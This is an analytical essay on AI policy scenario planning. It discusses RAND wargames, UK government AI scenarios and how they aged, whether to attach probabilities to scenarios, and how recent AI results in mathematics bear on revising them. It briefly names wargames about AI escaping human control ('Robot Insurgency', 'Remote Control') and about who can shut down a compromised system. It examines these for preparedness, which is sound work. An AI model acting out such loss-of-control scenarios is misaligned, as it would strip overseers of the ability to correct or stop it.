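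RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games about economic disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could respond. They expected income tax revenue to shrink as demands on public spending rose, and found no easy way to keep pace with China without worsening instability at home. The recommendations include emergency funds that lawmakers approve in advance, with job losses above a set threshold serving as the warning sign that releases them.

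A second RAND report covers 26 games held from June 2025 to February 2026. The games used five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Remote Control, to explore a period when technical control, economic stability and public legitimacy might all collapse. A third RAND report covers 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios, from October 2025 to February 2026. The three figures shouldn't be added together, because some games may appear in more than one report. The periods overlap, and the two sets of 26 share a scenario. RAND's centre says it has run hundreds of these simulations in all.

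None of this shows how likely the crises are, however many games are run, because the designers choose the crisis and the players start from there. The players are not a random sample of opinion either. In the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 of the 50 places went to analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and the organisers looked for officials with some connection to AI or national security. Asking players afterwards how likely the crisis is would be even less reliable, since imagining an event tends to make it seem more probable.

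The games are better evidence about preparedness. If experienced officials cannot say who has the power to shut down a compromised system, either no such power exists or the people who need it don't know about it, and somebody still has to check which. The players' assumptions are informative too. In another of the games, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. An official running a game about licensing should therefore settle the definition first, or run the game once with each definition.

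### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science does not assess how likely its scenarios are, because it holds that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations presents its scenarios as plausible trajectories. There are good reasons to leave out probabilities. Experts disagree too much to settle on any, and readers might ignore a disastrous scenario if it were given a 5 per cent chance.

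Critics answer that people who have to make a decision will supply their own weights, usually equal ones. But there is more than one way to weight a set equally. Take-Off has a 20 per cent chance if each of the five British scenarios gets the same weight, but 33 per cent if each of the three trajectories does, because it is the only scenario on its trajectory. This difference can change the choice of policy. Suppose the official matches the three trajectories to the slow, fast and safe, and fast and unsafe futures used to compare regimes. With the invented scores from that comparison, light rules were best if the unsafe future had a chance below 29 per cent, and licensing was best just above that. The official would therefore choose light rules after weighting the scenarios equally and licensing after weighting the trajectories equally, though both methods would seem neutral.

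In 2001, climate researchers disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, after the IPCC presented its 40 emissions scenarios as equally valid. Stephen Schneider argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that policymakers need to know how likely the outcomes are, and that if experts won't estimate this, less qualified people will. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that probabilities in natural science come from repeated measurements, which nobody can make of a society's future, and they feared that experts' guesses would be mistaken for knowledge.

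Both had a point, but later events seem to favour Schneider's worry about users. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that many people were treating the highest-emissions pathway in a later scenario set as the expected outcome. So users do assign their own weights to scenarios, and they don't always weight them equally.

It is also hard to keep likelihood out of a scenario report. The Government Office for Science expects the frontier to remain highly concentrated, and a reader can reasonably infer that the Open Frontier scenario is unlikely. Anyone who names warning signs also has to judge how likely each sign is in each future.

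Conditional forecasts are a middle course. Forecasters assume that Open Frontier has come about and estimate what would follow, for example how likely a licensing authority would be to stop a dangerous model from reaching British customers. They don't estimate how likely the scenario itself is. The minister then states openly how much weight each scenario gets, and officials can show at what weight the decision would change.

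Forecasters can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, so they will never be able to test most forecasts about 2030 scenarios. Conditions that resolve within a year or two are better. A forecast conditional on a policy also does not measure the policy's effect. If governments tend to introduce licensing after a serious accident, accidents may be more common in futures with licensing even though licensing prevents some of them. To estimate the effect of licensing, the forecaster has to compare the same future with and without it.

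Leaving out exact probabilities seems right for a scenario set that many departments share. But its authors should say which scenarios they consider much less likely than others, since they already hint at this. They should also warn readers that an outcome isn't more likely just because it appears in more of the scenarios.

### How the British set aged

The Government Office for Science prepared its first set quickly for a summit in November 2023 and warned that parts of it might soon be out of date. An annex to the 2026 update matches four of the old scenarios to new ones. The table compares their scores on the five drivers both sets share, with the old score first.

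| Old and new scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI "Wild West" → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

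Ten of the 20 scores changed. The annex explains six of the changes and passes over four, each of a single point. (It also gives Slow Burn's new access score as 2, though the scenario itself has 3.)

The largest change is in the last row. The office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because the two old scenarios overlapped. Both had a capability score of 5, but in one the models were open and unsafe (5 for access, 1 for safety), and in the other they were closed and fairly safe (1 and 4). Take-Off scores 2 for access and 1 for safety. The 2023 set had two very different worlds with extremely capable AI, and the 2026 set has only one. The merger made room for Augmented Growth, but it removed that variation from the scenarios with the highest stakes.

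The table does not show the most important revision, which was to the capability scale itself. In 2023, the lowest score meant systems that respond when a person asks, under human oversight. In AI Disappoints, which is set in 2030, AI struggles with complex reasoning, and only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use even semi-autonomous agents. But by June 2026 the office was reporting models that could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, so the old lowest score was out of date about four years before 2030. A score of 1 now means AI that automates many digital tasks. The "1 → 1" in the first row is therefore a large rise in capability, and the change from 3 to 1 in the second may not be a fall.

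The older scenarios included events that readers could check early. AI Disappoints, for example, has an "AI bust" in 2025 that sets off a brief financial crisis. The largest technology firms instead more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025.

### Testing the new floor

At the lowest capability level in the scenario set the office published in June 2026, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs" or keep learning once in use. On 6 October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. David Harvey (2026) explains in a note on the algorithm that experts had widely believed *n* log *n* steps to be the best possible. Understanding AI (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that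 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

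Whether these results contradict the lowest trajectory depends on the word "autonomously". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because a person guided the approach, the results don't contradict that wording. But "supports scientific discoveries" no longer fairly describes AI in mathematics. The office lists mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts only in its middle trajectory. Its examples in the lowest trajectory are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation.

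Mathematics is also a special case because a computer can check a proof line by line, which gives an AI system reliable feedback. Nobody can check a negotiating strategy or a theory of ageing that way. So the results don't show that progress will continue in every field, and a slowdown by 2030 remains possible. But any slowdown would start from a higher level of capability, since AI will not lose what it can already do. The floor should now include AI that produces breakthroughs in mathematics with some human guidance and supports discovery elsewhere.

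### When to revise

The British experience suggests when to move a bound, add a driver or start again. A bound needs *moving* when events have passed the end of a scale, or when nobody can still describe how the world could reach that end by the scenario's date. A driver needs *adding* when people who agree on the facts score the same world differently because one driver covers two things that no longer change together. The office added one when it separated job losses from AI use. The set needs *starting again* when the present no longer fits the opening of most storylines, or when the reasons for rejecting combinations no longer hold.

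The mathematics results justify moving a bound, and may soon justify adding a driver. If AI keeps producing proofs but remains mediocre at open-ended work, one expert will score its capability at 1 and another at 3, and the set will need separate drivers for fields where a computer can check the answer and fields where it can't. The results don't yet justify starting again, because they provide little evidence about access, security or cooperation.

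A team that moves a bound also has to repeat the checks that relied on it. Experts who rejected a combination because weak AI could not cause it were assuming the old lower bound on capability. The official should start with Slow Burn, where the authority had little to do, and ask whether that is still true when even the least capable AI in the set can help prove the Riemann hypothesis.
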